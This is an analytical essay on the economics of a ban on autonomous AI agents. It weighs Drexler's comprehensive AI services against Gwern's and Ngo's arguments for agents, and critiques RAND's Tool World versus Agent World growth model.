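# The economic value of autonomous AI agents as an incentive to evade a ban

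## Agents, services and the value at stake in a ban

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues an open-ended goal over time, choosing its own tasks and acting without a person's approval of each step. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would prohibit such agents but allow AI systems that complete a bounded task and then stop. Complying with such a ban means forgoing whatever an agent could do that a permitted system cannot do, or cannot do as cheaply. A violator would gain the value of that difference, minus the share that goes to customers and competitors and minus the expected penalty. The larger the difference, the more regulators would need heavy penalties, close inspection or both.

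### Comprehensive AI services

The idea of an economy that works without such agents owes most to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that writers on advanced AI had been too quick to picture it as a single mind-like machine with goals of its own. In his view, the AI that people actually used had been built by outside developers for particular tasks, such as translating text, recognising faces and steering cars. He defined services as tasks that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another piece of software. A typical service, he wrote, delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

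His standard example is translation. A translator does better work the more it knows about history, chemistry and human motives, and a machine translator could in principle know more about all of them than any person does. Its job is still only to translate the text it is given, and the job ends when the translation is finished. Acquiring money or guarding against being switched off would only waste its resources.

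Drexler's larger claim was that a pool of such services could do everything people had hoped for from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to take on any intellectual task. The pool can grow because AI research consists of tasks that AI can take over piece by piece. When a client wants something new, some services identify what the client needs and suggest designs, while others build the system, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Only the pool as a whole has to be general. He called the result comprehensive AI services. In his *Book Review* of the report on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of one superhuman service that runs presidential campaigns and another that designs rockets, neither of which can do the other's work.

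Drexler offered this both as a description of where AI was heading and as a pattern for developers to follow. He thought the incentive to build risky, self-transforming agents was "remarkably small", a judgement that the essayist Gwern Branwen and others dispute on economic grounds. Drexler still expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it. A services world is an economy in which bounded services are legal and widespread, and that prevention takes the form of a legal ban on autonomous general agents.

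### Where the lines fall

Such a law needs to define tools, bounded services and autonomous agents, and software work provides examples of each. A tool helps a person do a task but never completes it for them, such as a code editor that suggests the next line for the programmer to accept or reject. A bounded service completes a defined task within set time, resources and permissions, then stops. For example, it might take a bug report from a programmer and return a tested fix. An autonomous agent would manage the whole software product, monitoring how customers used it and deciding what to build next for as long as nobody shut it down.

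Most people use the word "agent" more loosely. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that preceded the report of the same name, Drexler (2018) conceded that the word has no sharp definition, but he was inclined to apply it to any system that plans, acts in the world and is best thought of as directed toward goals. That includes self-driving cars, which he was content to call services too, since each trip is a bounded task. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) use the word for systems that take general instructions and carry out complex plans with little oversight, such as OpenAI's programming system Codex. On the definitions above, the car is a bounded service, and so is Codex when it works on a single assignment.

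A coding system that works unsupervised for twelve hours on one assigned ticket (a single logged request or fault) can still be a bounded service, even though it makes many small choices along the way. It qualifies if a person wrote the ticket, set the system's permissions and computing budget beforehand, and can count on it to stop when the repair passes its tests or the budget runs out. It would become an autonomous agent if it could open tickets for itself or extend its own budget. A ban defined this way would therefore leave long unsupervised runs legal, and users would still avoid much of the human time and delay involved in instructing, checking and approving an AI system's work.

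High-frequency trading is harder to classify. The algorithm buys and sells securities within fractions of a second, so nobody can approve its trades one at a time. Drexler grouped financial trading with missile guidance among the "tactical" tasks in which speed favours machine control, and his model allows for both. The classification depends largely on what the trading firm has decided in advance. An algorithm with a fixed strategy, a list of securities, a cap on its positions and a closing time qualifies as a bounded service, although its aim, profit, has no natural end. If it may choose its own markets, borrow money and devise new strategies, it is an autonomous agent. Hadfield and Koh borrow an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a system is told to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction sets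 a target, a rough deadline and a budget, but it is still open-ended because the system has to decide what work to do.

The hardest case is a chain of services that a script restarts indefinitely. Suppose one service picks products to sell, another writes the advertisements, a third reads the sales figures, and a short program restarts the chain with those figures as input. Each run is bounded, but the chain as a whole runs a business. Drexler recognised that combinations of services could reproduce the behaviour of a unitary AGI, and he found "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A sensible ban would classify the chain by who chooses its next task. A script that translates each night's incoming mail also restarts indefinitely, but a person fixed its task once, and Monday's translations do not determine what it does on Tuesday. In the sales chain, each run sets the work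 of the next with no person in between, which makes the chain an autonomous agent. An inspector who examined only the components would find nothing illegal, and the cheapest way to build an illicit agent may be to assemble it from legal services.

No law banning autonomous agents as such had come to light by late October 2026. The nearest proposals concern superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes two of them. A British private member's bill would prohibit systems able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing the authorities, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed an Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. Elsewhere governments have favoured regulation. Baker Botts' *AI Legal Watch* (2026) reports that China's new rules impose compliance duties on autonomous agents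 according to risk. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate risks or face fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). An Estonian draft bill would let private individuals register one agent each under a special code, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. Hadfield and Koh point out that the infrastructure for identifying AI agents is still missing, and a ban would presumably need some of it, as registration would.

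### The agent value gap

Imagine that a ban is in force and a firm is considering whether to break it. The total that an agent would earn for the firm does not settle the question, because the firm can earn some of that total legally. What it stands to gain from the agent is the agent value gap:

agent value gap = V(agent) − V(best legal service)

Here V is the yearly value a user gets from using a system for a given purpose, minus the costs of computing, supervision and the system's mistakes. The figures below are invented and cover two firms that do different kinds of work.

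| | Insurer handling claims | Owner of an online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an autonomous agent | $10.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Value of the best bounded service | $9.8 million | $0.3 million |
| Value of the best tool | $6.0 million | $0.2 million |
| Gap if services are legal | $0.2 million | $0.7 million |
| Gap if only tools are legal | $4.0 million | $0.8 million |

With services legal, the shop owner has three and a half times as much to gain from evading the ban as the insurer has, even though the total value in the top row is ten times higher for the insurer. Insurance claims arrive one at a time, each with a beginning and an end, so a bounded service can deal with nearly all of them. The shop's profit comes from a stream of decisions about stock, prices and advertising, and an owner who uses services has to keep issuing new instructions. An expected penalty of $0.5 million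 a year would deter the insurer but not the shop owner, so a regulator who went by total value would watch the wrong firm.

The last row shows how much depends on the scope of the ban. If the law allows only tools, the value to subtract is that of the best tool, and the insurer's gap rises from $0.2 million to $4 million. Permitting services as well as tools cannot lower the value of the best legal option, so it never widens the gap. In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a growth model that compares an economy with AI only as a tool and an economy with AI as autonomous workers and researchers. The difference between those scenarios presumably includes a good deal of value that bounded services could supply under a ban that permits them.

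A better underlying model raises the value of both agents and services, so progress in AI widens the gap in value between them only if agents benefit more. Where an unchecked mistake costs more than a human check, the gap is negative: the service is worth more than the agent, and nobody has a reason to evade the ban.

### Whose value

The V in the formula is value to the user. Published figures for the economic value of AI often measure something else, and they say different things about incentives:

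- Output, which economists usually measure as gross domestic product (GDP), is the market value of what an economy produces for final use. It indicates what a country would forgo under a ban, and so how tempted its government might be to allow agents, but it says little about what one evader would pocket.
- User surplus is what a product is worth to its user minus the price. It shows how much more the user would pay, or risk, before giving the product up.
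- Vendor revenue is what sellers take in. It shows the size of a market and is a poor guide to motive, since a seller may spend all of it on computing.
- Private profit is what a firm has left after its costs, and it is the most direct measure of a firm's reason to break the law.
- Rent is income taken from others through position or speed, without a matching increase in total output. It can tempt people strongly when society as a whole gains nothing, though each evader's share tends to shrink as more of them chase it.

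The relevant measure of the incentive to evade a ban is the private gain from evasion, which is the part of the agent value gap that the person, firm or state breaking the ban can keep, before penalties. This can differ greatly from the gain to society. An agent might make a discovery that everyone else copies within a year, making the total gain large but the evader's share small. An evader might also profit from an agent that trades faster than its competitors, even though this adds almost nothing to output.

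### The argument in four premises

The fear that a ban on agents would not hold can now be put as an argument.

1. Autonomous agents are worth much more than the best legal services.
2. An evader can keep the difference.
3. The difference sets what evaders will pay for an illicit agent.
4. Enforcement must outweigh the difference.

If all four are true, then as agents become more useful relative to services, a state must spend or threaten more to keep people from using agents, and at some point it may be unable to stop them.

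The premises can fail separately. Drexler in effect denies the first, at least for self-transforming AGI agents, while Slate Star Codex argues that people will face pressure to build agents if services turn out to be less effective. Hadfield and Koh ask how much efficiency firms lose by having to keep humans in the loop, and leave the question open. An evader could plausibly keep the difference if it is a rent, but much less plausibly if it comes from a discovery that others can copy.

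The claim about price is true only as an upper limit. The illicit premium is the amount by which a banned agent's price exceeds that of the best legal service, and no sensible buyer would pay a premium larger than the private gain. Competition among sellers could push the premium well below that limit, and so could buyers' ability to chain legal services together themselves.

The claim about enforcement also needs restating, because a penalty has to outweigh the evader's private gain, which may be only a fraction of the gap. The deterrence condition is that the expected penalty, meaning the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, must be at least as large as that gain. If the shop owner above could keep the whole $0.7 million and faced a one-in-ten chance of punishment each year, the penalty would have to be $7 million. If competitors' responses left the owner with only $0.1 million,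 a $1 million penalty would be enough. No penalty would be needed if services could match agents at running a shop, so the need for one depends largely on whether autonomy adds anything that a well-designed service cannot.

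## Why autonomy might or might not add value

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* defends in detail the claim that agents are worth more than the alternatives. He argues that people slow down any process that has to wait for them, that an agent can do whatever a tool can and more, and that a system that chooses its own actions also learns and reasons better. He concludes that users of agents would outcompete users of tools, and he calls reliance on tools a highly unstable equilibrium. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but he expects the competitive pressure to continue.

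The proposal he attacks is stricter than a ban that permits bounded services. It would limit AI to supplying information, such as a classification or a prediction, and people would approve and carry out every action. A bounded service can act on its own within the limits of its task, so each of his reasons may not apply to it, even if they all hold against such a tool.

### People as the bottleneck

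Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much faster a process can run when only part of it speeds up. Let h be the share of the original working time that people must still put in, and let s be the number of times faster the AI does the rest. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can approach 1/h but never exceed it.

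| Share people must still do (h) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit (1/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Gwern's example of the 50% case is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the algorithm can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. In his reverse case, the step that speeds up took only 10% of the time to begin with. He says output can then rise by at most 10%, although the exact figure is about 11%, because work that took 100 minutes would still take 90.

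The formula also gives the benefit of removing people altogether. If the AI did their share at its own speed, the process would run 1 + h(s − 1) times as fast as it did with them. With h at 10%, removing people would make the process 1.9 times as fast if the AI works at ten times human speed, and 10.9 times as fast if it works at a hundred times human speed. Gwern is therefore right that the gain from replacing the human grows as the AI improves. He adds that a firm may then accept an AI that is worse than a person in other respects.

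How much of this gain requires an agent depends on how much work people still do when they use a service. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours (all figures here are invented). With a tool, the person still does half of it. With a service, the person spends 24 minutes, or 1% of the original time, writing the instructions and checking the result. If the AI works at a hundred times human speed, the job takes about 20 hours with the tool, 48 minutes with the service and 24 minutes with an agent that needs no human help. Switching from the tool to the service saves more than 19 hours, and switching from the service to the agent saves another 24 minutes.

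Those 24 minutes would hardly matter to a firm that repairs software, but they would be too long for a trader racing competitors to the same price. Firms can also hire more reviewers and run many jobs at once, which raises total output but adds wages and doesn't speed up any single job. The bottleneck is therefore a strong argument against permitting only tools. It applies to services mainly where delay itself is costly or where instructions keep coming, as with the shop owner.

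### The option to act and the cost of mistakes

Gwern's second reason is a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent that only communicates is in effect a tool, so an agent can match a tool by only communicating when acting would not help, and can do better by acting when it would. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough horizon to benefit from its experiments.

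The same reasoning works for services, since an agent could take one assignment, finish it and stop. But the proof compares what the systems could do at their best, and an owner has to pay for what they do in practice. If the owner cannot tell in advance whether the agent will refrain from a harmful act, somebody must either watch it or bear the loss. A human check is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

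where p is the chance of a serious mistake, d is the share of such mistakes that the check prevents, L is the loss from each one and c is the cost of checking. Take a check that costs $50 and prevents 80% of mistakes, each of which would cost $10,000. If the system errs once in a hundred runs, the check prevents an average loss of $80 per run and pays for itself. If the system errs once in a thousand runs, the check prevents only $8 and the owner does better without it.

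A check can even do harm, which makes d negative. Gwern's evidence is "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. Grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people chose among moves that several programs suggested. He says that from about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the program's openings.

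Chess suits this argument unusually well because a lost game does little harm and a long record of games shows whether the human partner helps. A firm whose failures are rare and expensive has no such record, so it may not know p or d until after a disaster. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, where losses mounted before anyone could work out what had gone wrong and intervene. He treats that risk as something a firm must accept to compete in a market too fast for human approval, but his proof does not count such losses against autonomy.

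His examples of what people want from AI support the case for services more than he acknowledges. He writes that people want to be at their destination rather than to get good directions from Google Maps, that they want to find a particular photograph, and that a military commander wants a drone to strike its target. In each case the user wants the system to act, but the task has an end, so a self-driving taxi, an image search and a single mission can all be bounded services. His remaining example is an investor who wants "a money pump" rather than excellent advice on which stock to buy. That wish has no natural end, and a service can meet it only one assignment at a time.

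### Acting in order to learn

Gwern's third reason, which he considers more important than the economic one, is that a system will learn more from the same resources if it can choose what to look at, how long to compute and what data to collect. He argues that this is true even if the system will eventually only answer questions.

A system that chooses which cases to learn from can need far fewer of them. In an idealised example, a system must find the cut-off score that separates two groups, and must pay for the correct answer in each case it examines. With cases picked at random, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to bring its error down to ε. If it chooses each case itself, it can halve the remaining range every time, so the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For an error of 1%, it needs about seven cases instead of about a hundred. Real problems are noisier, and Gwern concedes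 that such methods are harder to build and can need much more computing in training. He still expects them to win in the end because their final performance is better. He gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that reached professional level by imitating human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

But most of the choices on his list take place inside a computation, during training or in the design of the network. None of them requires a system to have a standing goal in the world or the freedom to set its own tasks. A developer could use all of them to build a translation service that stops at the end of the text. Even experiments on real customers can have limits. A pricing service, for example, could test prices within a fixed range for a month and then report the results. Such a service would lack the freedom to decide which question to investigate next.

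Drexler adds that machines need not learn separately. Self-driving cars pool their experience, so a thousand of them gather it a thousand times as fast as one, and the developer can test each upgrade before releasing it. Pooling also reduces the human time and delay involved in instructing, checking and approving. A single independent machine that needed human advice in every unfamiliar situation might be intolerable to supervise, but a large fleet needs the advice only once for each situation. An evader who ran one hidden agent would have only that agent's experience to learn from. The agent could still start from the same trained model as the legal services, so it would fall behind only in what those services learned afterwards.

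### Research and strategy without agents

Drexler says people who expect AGI agents to be built believe either that self-improving AI will produce them anyway or that they will be too valuable not to build. He answers both arguments with the automated AI research already described. This research improves AI without any system modifying itself, and it can provide new services as clients need them, so he thinks clients would gain little by buying an AGI agent. He accepts that these services may include agents with stable, bounded capabilities, but in his scheme progress does not depend on them.

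He also argues that a single agent would be no simpler, because it would have to perform the same functions as the services. Combining them in one system would hide that work, not reduce it. The developer could no longer test the parts separately, compare rival designs or use independent systems to look for flaws.

As for delay, he distinguishes basic research from its applications. New algorithms need not affect the world directly, so producing them requires very little human intervention. In applications, he calls human oversight "a source of value", because its purpose is to get people what they want. Someone designing a house with an AI would spend some of the time deciding what sort of house they want. Under Amdahl's law that time is a bottleneck, but an agent could eliminate it only by guessing what the person would choose.

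Drexler applies similar reasoning to competition between firms and between states. The need for speed may force people to hand over tactical decisions, but strategic plans unfold over longer periods, so quality matters more. An AI able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and in an emergency a leader could scan the list and choose by instinct. Plans made slowly can also allow for fast reactions. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and the strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, since the risks of giving it up would grow as the benefits shrank.

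The case that autonomy adds little value is weaker where decisions are neither tactical nor strategic. Any one of a shop owner's small choices could wait an hour for approval, but approving hundreds of them a week would be a full-time job. Drexler might reply that the owner should set a policy and let services apply it, but that doesn't work if the policy needs constant revision.

Drexler's argument also depends partly on his definitions. By "comprehensive" he means much what others mean by "general", so anyone who thinks an agent could do more has, in his view, either misunderstood the model or rejected it. This addresses which results services can deliver, but not how much human time they require, which an evader would also compare. Drexler was also arguing mainly against self-modifying AGI, whereas a ban would also cover an agent of modest ability that ran a shop. He accepted that people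 might well build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, and gave "money-maximizers" as an example.

### Integration across tasks

Drexler's critics expect somebody to build the agent because joining tasks together pays. Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019), about Drexler's comprehensive AI services, argues that some work does not divide neatly. To write it, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services for understanding an idea and writing an essay would share that impression. Developers could require every module to have a role that people understand, but he expects such systems to be outcompeted by ones that learn their own internal organisation. Many tasks also draw on the same mental abilities, so he thinks it would be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a system that learns new tasks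 quickly.

Ngo applies the same argument to chief executives. When a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the firm has no reason to keep the executive, and it may end up giving its combined systems an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. He says Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The scenario also casts doubt on Drexler's expectation that leaders will keep their authority, since shareholders may take it from them.

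Language models have since settled part of this dispute, though not entirely in either man's favour. Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) points out that Drexler's report appeared two months before GPT-2, so it could not have taken account of foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Barnett thought Drexler's account needed updating, though its core might still be right. Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and conceded that foundation models weakened his argument about complexity, because one system now had a broad range of abilities. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he considered their development likely. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be worth more. He argued that general models could fill narrow roles, and that adapting them to those roles made them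 cheaper and more reliable.

This concession helps services as much as agents. The ban limits the task a service is assigned, so the system may legally integrate any range of abilities. One large model could understand Drexler's ideas, write the essay and then stop. The ban would prohibit integration over time, in which a system uses what it learned in one task to choose the next. A user can partly make up for this by supplying notes from earlier runs, but somebody still has to choose the next task.

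The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks tools and agents specialise more than they compete. In his view, nearly all the computing behind a model's intelligence goes into training it to predict a fixed body of data, and a light layer on top turns it into a chatbot or an agent. He wrote this about models of the GPT-3.5 generation, and developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. If his description still broadly holds, legal services would have most of an agent's intelligence, which would keep the agent value gap down, and an evader would need to add only the light layer.

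*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes the laboratories' work on "agentic" AI to good business sense and users' wishes. That shows users want systems that act, but much of what companies sell as "agentic" finishes an assigned task and stops. Its success is therefore little evidence of what customers would pay for an AI that sets its own tasks.

### The cost of verification

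A system that works without supervision produces value only if someone can rely on the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theoretical model around this condition. In it the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time, human experience and how long mistakes take to show. They sort work by these two costs:

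| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

On one account, chat, images and short pieces of code caught on early because a person can judge them in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks with higher stakes, more of its work moves into the "runaway risk zone". Output may then grow exponentially, but people's capacity to verify it caps its realised value. The cap could persist even if AI automated 99% of execution, because the remaining 1%, essential oversight, would hold back growth. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up in that case to a hundredfold, which still leaves room for an enormous economic change.

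This half of the argument supports Drexler. Catalini and colleagues advise firms to have people set the intention, machines do the work, and people verify the result and answer for it. A bounded service fits that pattern because it returns a finished result that people can inspect. An agent with an open-ended goal produces a stream of decisions, many of which make sense only in light of earlier ones. Verifying them would cost its owner more, which would reduce any economic advantage the agent has over the service.

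Catalini and colleagues' warning about competition supports Gwern's argument. A firm that deploys unverified agents keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk, so skipping the check can be "privately rational", in their words. In the earlier example, a $50 check prevented an average loss of $80. If customers and other firms bear half of each loss, the check saves the firm only $40, less than it costs, so the firm drops it. As a small-scale precedent, Catalini and colleagues cite the "secret cyborgs" described by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, employees who use AI against the rules to produce more and hide it from their managers.

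AI could also do some of the verifying, but they disagree with Drexler, who counts on diverse systems to criticise one another's work. They argue that an AI auditor is likely to share the blind spots of the system it audits, and so to produce false confidence. Two systems that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but if they miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing and the full 10% get through. How much a second system helps probably varies by field. Software can check a formal proof line by line without sharing the prover's blind spots, but no such procedure exists for a business plan.

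Verification may also offer the least protection where evasion is most tempting. Someone who tells an agent to make money can check the result by looking at the account balance, but the balance does not show whether the agent broke the law, harmed a third party or took a risk that has not yet caused losses. An evader who expects others to bear the consequences has little reason to find out.

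## Economy-wide forecasts with and without agents

A government deciding whether to keep a ban on agents would want to know what the ban costs the whole country. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for RAND, tries to estimate this by modeling economic growth from 2025 to 2045. It compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI systems can multiply and do any job at least as well as a person. Sytsma treats the two worlds as the extremes of what could happen and doesn't expect either to come about in full.

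### How the RAND model works

Both worlds start in 2025 with the same output, capital, population and technology. Their production functions, the equations that turn those inputs into output, differ in one term:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × [A × (L + ωN)]^0.65

Y is output, K is physical capital, L is the number of human workers and A is the level of technology, which makes each worker more productive. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent is equivalent to. The exponents mean that 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35% and 1% more labour raises it by about 0.65%. In Tool World the supply of labour grows only as fast as the population, whose growth slows from 0.7% a year to 0.5%, while in Agent World firms can also add labour by buying computers.

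The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware, C:

N = χ × C

Here χ is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. Society spends a fixed share of its output on new hardware each year, the price of hardware falls by 15% a year, and some of the stock wears out (10% a year in the report's main text, 15% in its list of parameters). More output therefore pays for more hardware, which runs more agents, which produce more output.

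From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper, and an exponent, η, sets how sharply. At the assumed rate of decline, hardware in 2045 costs about 4% of what it did in 2025. Each unit of hardware then runs about 26 times as many agents as it did at first if η is 1, but only 1.4 times as many if η is 0.1. Sytsma calls this self-replication, although the equation would be the same if people ordered all the copies.

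Technology improves through research, and the ideas equation governs how fast:

growth rate of A = λ × R / A^φ

R is research effort, and λ is a constant that makes technology grow by 0.9% in the first year. The exponent φ, which he sets at 0.45, reflects evidence that ideas get harder to find. At that value, doubling A cuts the growth that the same researchers can achieve by about a quarter. (This version of the equation follows his explanation. In his printed equation, a larger φ would speed up discovery.) In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents join the research workforce, and each is worth one to 20 human researchers, or one to 10 in another passage.

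Sytsma ranks his parameters by how much evidence supports them. The ones that concern AI come near the bottom:

| Sytsma's label | Parameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly grounded | Boost that AI tools give a researcher | 10% to 90% |
| Weakly grounded | Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |
| Highly speculative | Human workers that one agent is worth (ω) | 1 to 10 |
| Highly speculative | Human researchers that one agent is worth | 1 to 20 |
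| Highly speculative | Agents per unit of hardware (χ) | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Pure speculation | Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 |
| Pure speculation | Response of agent numbers to cheaper hardware (η) | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Pure speculation | Change in φ as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 |

He ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random combination of values from these ranges, and compared the two worlds in each. The gap between them depended most on the number of agents per unit of hardware, whose range spans a factor of a thousand. The share of GDP spent on hardware and the agents' productivity in research also mattered a great deal. Nobody has measured any of these three quantities. He based the upper limit for the hardware share on a mobilisation like that of a country at war.

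### What the simulations produced

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Mean output in 2045 (Tool World = 1) | – | 1.00 | 3.55 |

The ratio of 3.55 is the most quotable of these results, but it doesn't describe a typical run. Compounding the median growth rates over 20 years gives a much smaller figure:

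(1.046 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65

The mean growth rates give a ratio of about 2.08, well below the mean ratio of 3.55. The mean ratio is higher because growth compounds, so a run with very fast growth raises the average far more than a run with slow growth lowers it. If nine runs in ten had ended at 1.65, the tenth would have needed to end at nearly 21 for the average to reach 3.55. Sytsma reports that Agent World ended several orders of magnitude richer than Tool World in some runs, and he urges caution about such results. A government that planned for the typical run would expect agents to make the economy about 65% larger, which is still a very large gain.

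In about 2% of the runs, agents added nothing and Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World, by about 0.1 percentage points a year on average. Sytsma attributes these cases to inefficient agents and a shortage of hardware. They may also arise because his equations include the boost that tools give to human researchers only in Tool World, so an Agent World with few agents has less research effort. A real economy that allowed agents could keep using tools too, so the slower growth in these runs is probably a quirk of the model and not evidence that agents could lower growth.

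He also grouped the runs by agents' share of the research workforce and found what he calls a threshold effect. Where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World grew only a little faster than Tool World. Where they made up at least 90%, Agent World was growing much faster by 2045, but his report gives three different figures for the advantage. It is more than 15 percentage points a year in the introduction, more than 30 in the discussion of the results, and 25 or more in both the list of key findings and Sytsma's summary on RAND's website.

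Sytsma's simulations don't establish his conclusion that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. He argues that only a very large force of AI researchers can overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but he did not vary the share of agents in research on its own. In runs where that share was high, agents were also plentiful in ordinary production. In the runs with the highest share, technology grew more slowly around 2040 than at the start, then recovered to 1.4 times its initial rate by 2045. If the initial rate was the 0.9% he assumes elsewhere, that is about 1.3% a year. This is far too little to account for an advantage of 15 points or more, so most of the advantage must have come from the agents' labour.

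### The price of doing without agents

Sytsma calculated how much safety would have to be worth for a government to find Tool World as attractive as Agent World. He added up each world's output through 2045, discounting future output by 8% a year. A planner who hardly minded risk would need a safety bonus worth 2.8 times total output in 2025. A very risk-averse planner would need only 1.2 times that output, because they would give less weight to the rare runs with enormous growth. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times.

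He considers the threshold relatively modest, since preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more. However, the only risk his planner takes into account is variation in output between runs. The model contains no catastrophes, so anyone using these figures has to make a separate estimate of the benefit of avoiding one.

His formula for the bonus also contains an error. He describes the bonus as the percentage by which Tool World's output would have to rise to match Agent World's, but the printed formula divides Tool World's value by Agent World's. If Tool World's value were 100 and Agent World's were 123, the description would give a bonus of 23% and the formula would give minus 19%. The published results seem to follow the description. He equates a 23% bonus with 2.8 years of 2025 output, so Tool World's total is about 12 years of output, which is almost exactly the value,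 at his discount rate, of an economy that grows by 2% a year for 20 years.

Sytsma also estimated the value of the takeoff coming one year earlier. At a discount rate of 8%, the median was 60% of a year's GDP, and the middle 90% of runs ranged from 20% to 380%. At the median, each month of delay would cost about 5% of a year's GDP. Any government that expected the ban to collapse would therefore have a strong reason to abandon it first.

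That estimate is probably too high because it includes growth that would have happened anyway. The calculation moves the whole path of output forward by a year from the takeoff onwards. By the same method, an economy with no agents that grew by 2% a year would gain about 20% of GDP from a "takeoff" one year earlier. Ordinary growth may account for about a third of the median.

### Tools against agents

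Tool World never allows AI to replace a worker, which is the main problem with using this model to judge a ban that permits bounded services. Even a service that settled one insurance claim and then stopped could exist only in Agent World, so the model compares agents to tools rather than to bounded services.

Nothing in the Agent World equations depends on open-ended goals or on a system choosing its own tasks. The term ωN stands for any AI labour that can do a person's work, and services run on the same hardware as agents. An invented case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that agents supply three times as much labour as people do, so that the total is four times what people supply alone. With capital and technology held fixed, the production function gives these results:

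| Share of the agents' labour that services could supply | Output under the ban (tools only = 1) | How much larger output would be with agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 146% |
| Half | 1.81 | 36% |
| 90% | 2.34 | 5% |

Sytsma's comparison corresponds to the top row. Services could also do much of the research, as Drexler proposed, which would narrow the gap further.

Tool World understates the value of even AI tools, because AI raises output in its production function only by helping researchers. A program that helps an office worker write letters faster adds nothing. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across a range of occupations, but he uses them only to set the boost for research. According to his production function, a 14% boost to all labour would raise output by about 9%, whereas in his simulations Tool World ends up only 3% richer than an economy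 with no AI.

He acknowledges several limitations, most of which make agents look more valuable than they might be. He assumes that agents and people are perfect substitutes, which rules out jobs that need both, and he accepts that growth would probably be much lower if human labour remained a bottleneck. He also assumes that developers have solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), so agents never cause an accident or need to be shut down. He assumes that workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into other work or leisure, with no unrest or political backlash. He sets no explicit limit on electricity, although he cites a projection that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level.

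On the other hand, he allows the difficulty of finding ideas to change only slightly as agents take over research. If AI made research much easier, agents could be worth more than the model suggests, but so could research services.

### Other forecasts of AI's value

Other economists have mostly asked what AI as a whole will add. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute run by the AI company Anthropic, cover the years to 2030. They divide work into tasks, and each task into instances, such as the review of one contract. AI can either assist a worker with an instance or complete it outright. To a first approximation, the gain in productivity (the output that a given amount of labour and capital can produce) is:

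gain = 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is the share of instances of those tasks in which people use it, and a is the gain in each of those instances, in logarithms. The middle scenario, which they call "substantial", has m at 30%, d at 40% and a at 0.45, so productivity rises by about 3%. GDP rises more, to 8.3% above its path without AI, because firms also invest in more capital. The corresponding figures for the modest and extreme scenarios are 1.6% and 32.4%. They attach no probabilities to the three scenarios.

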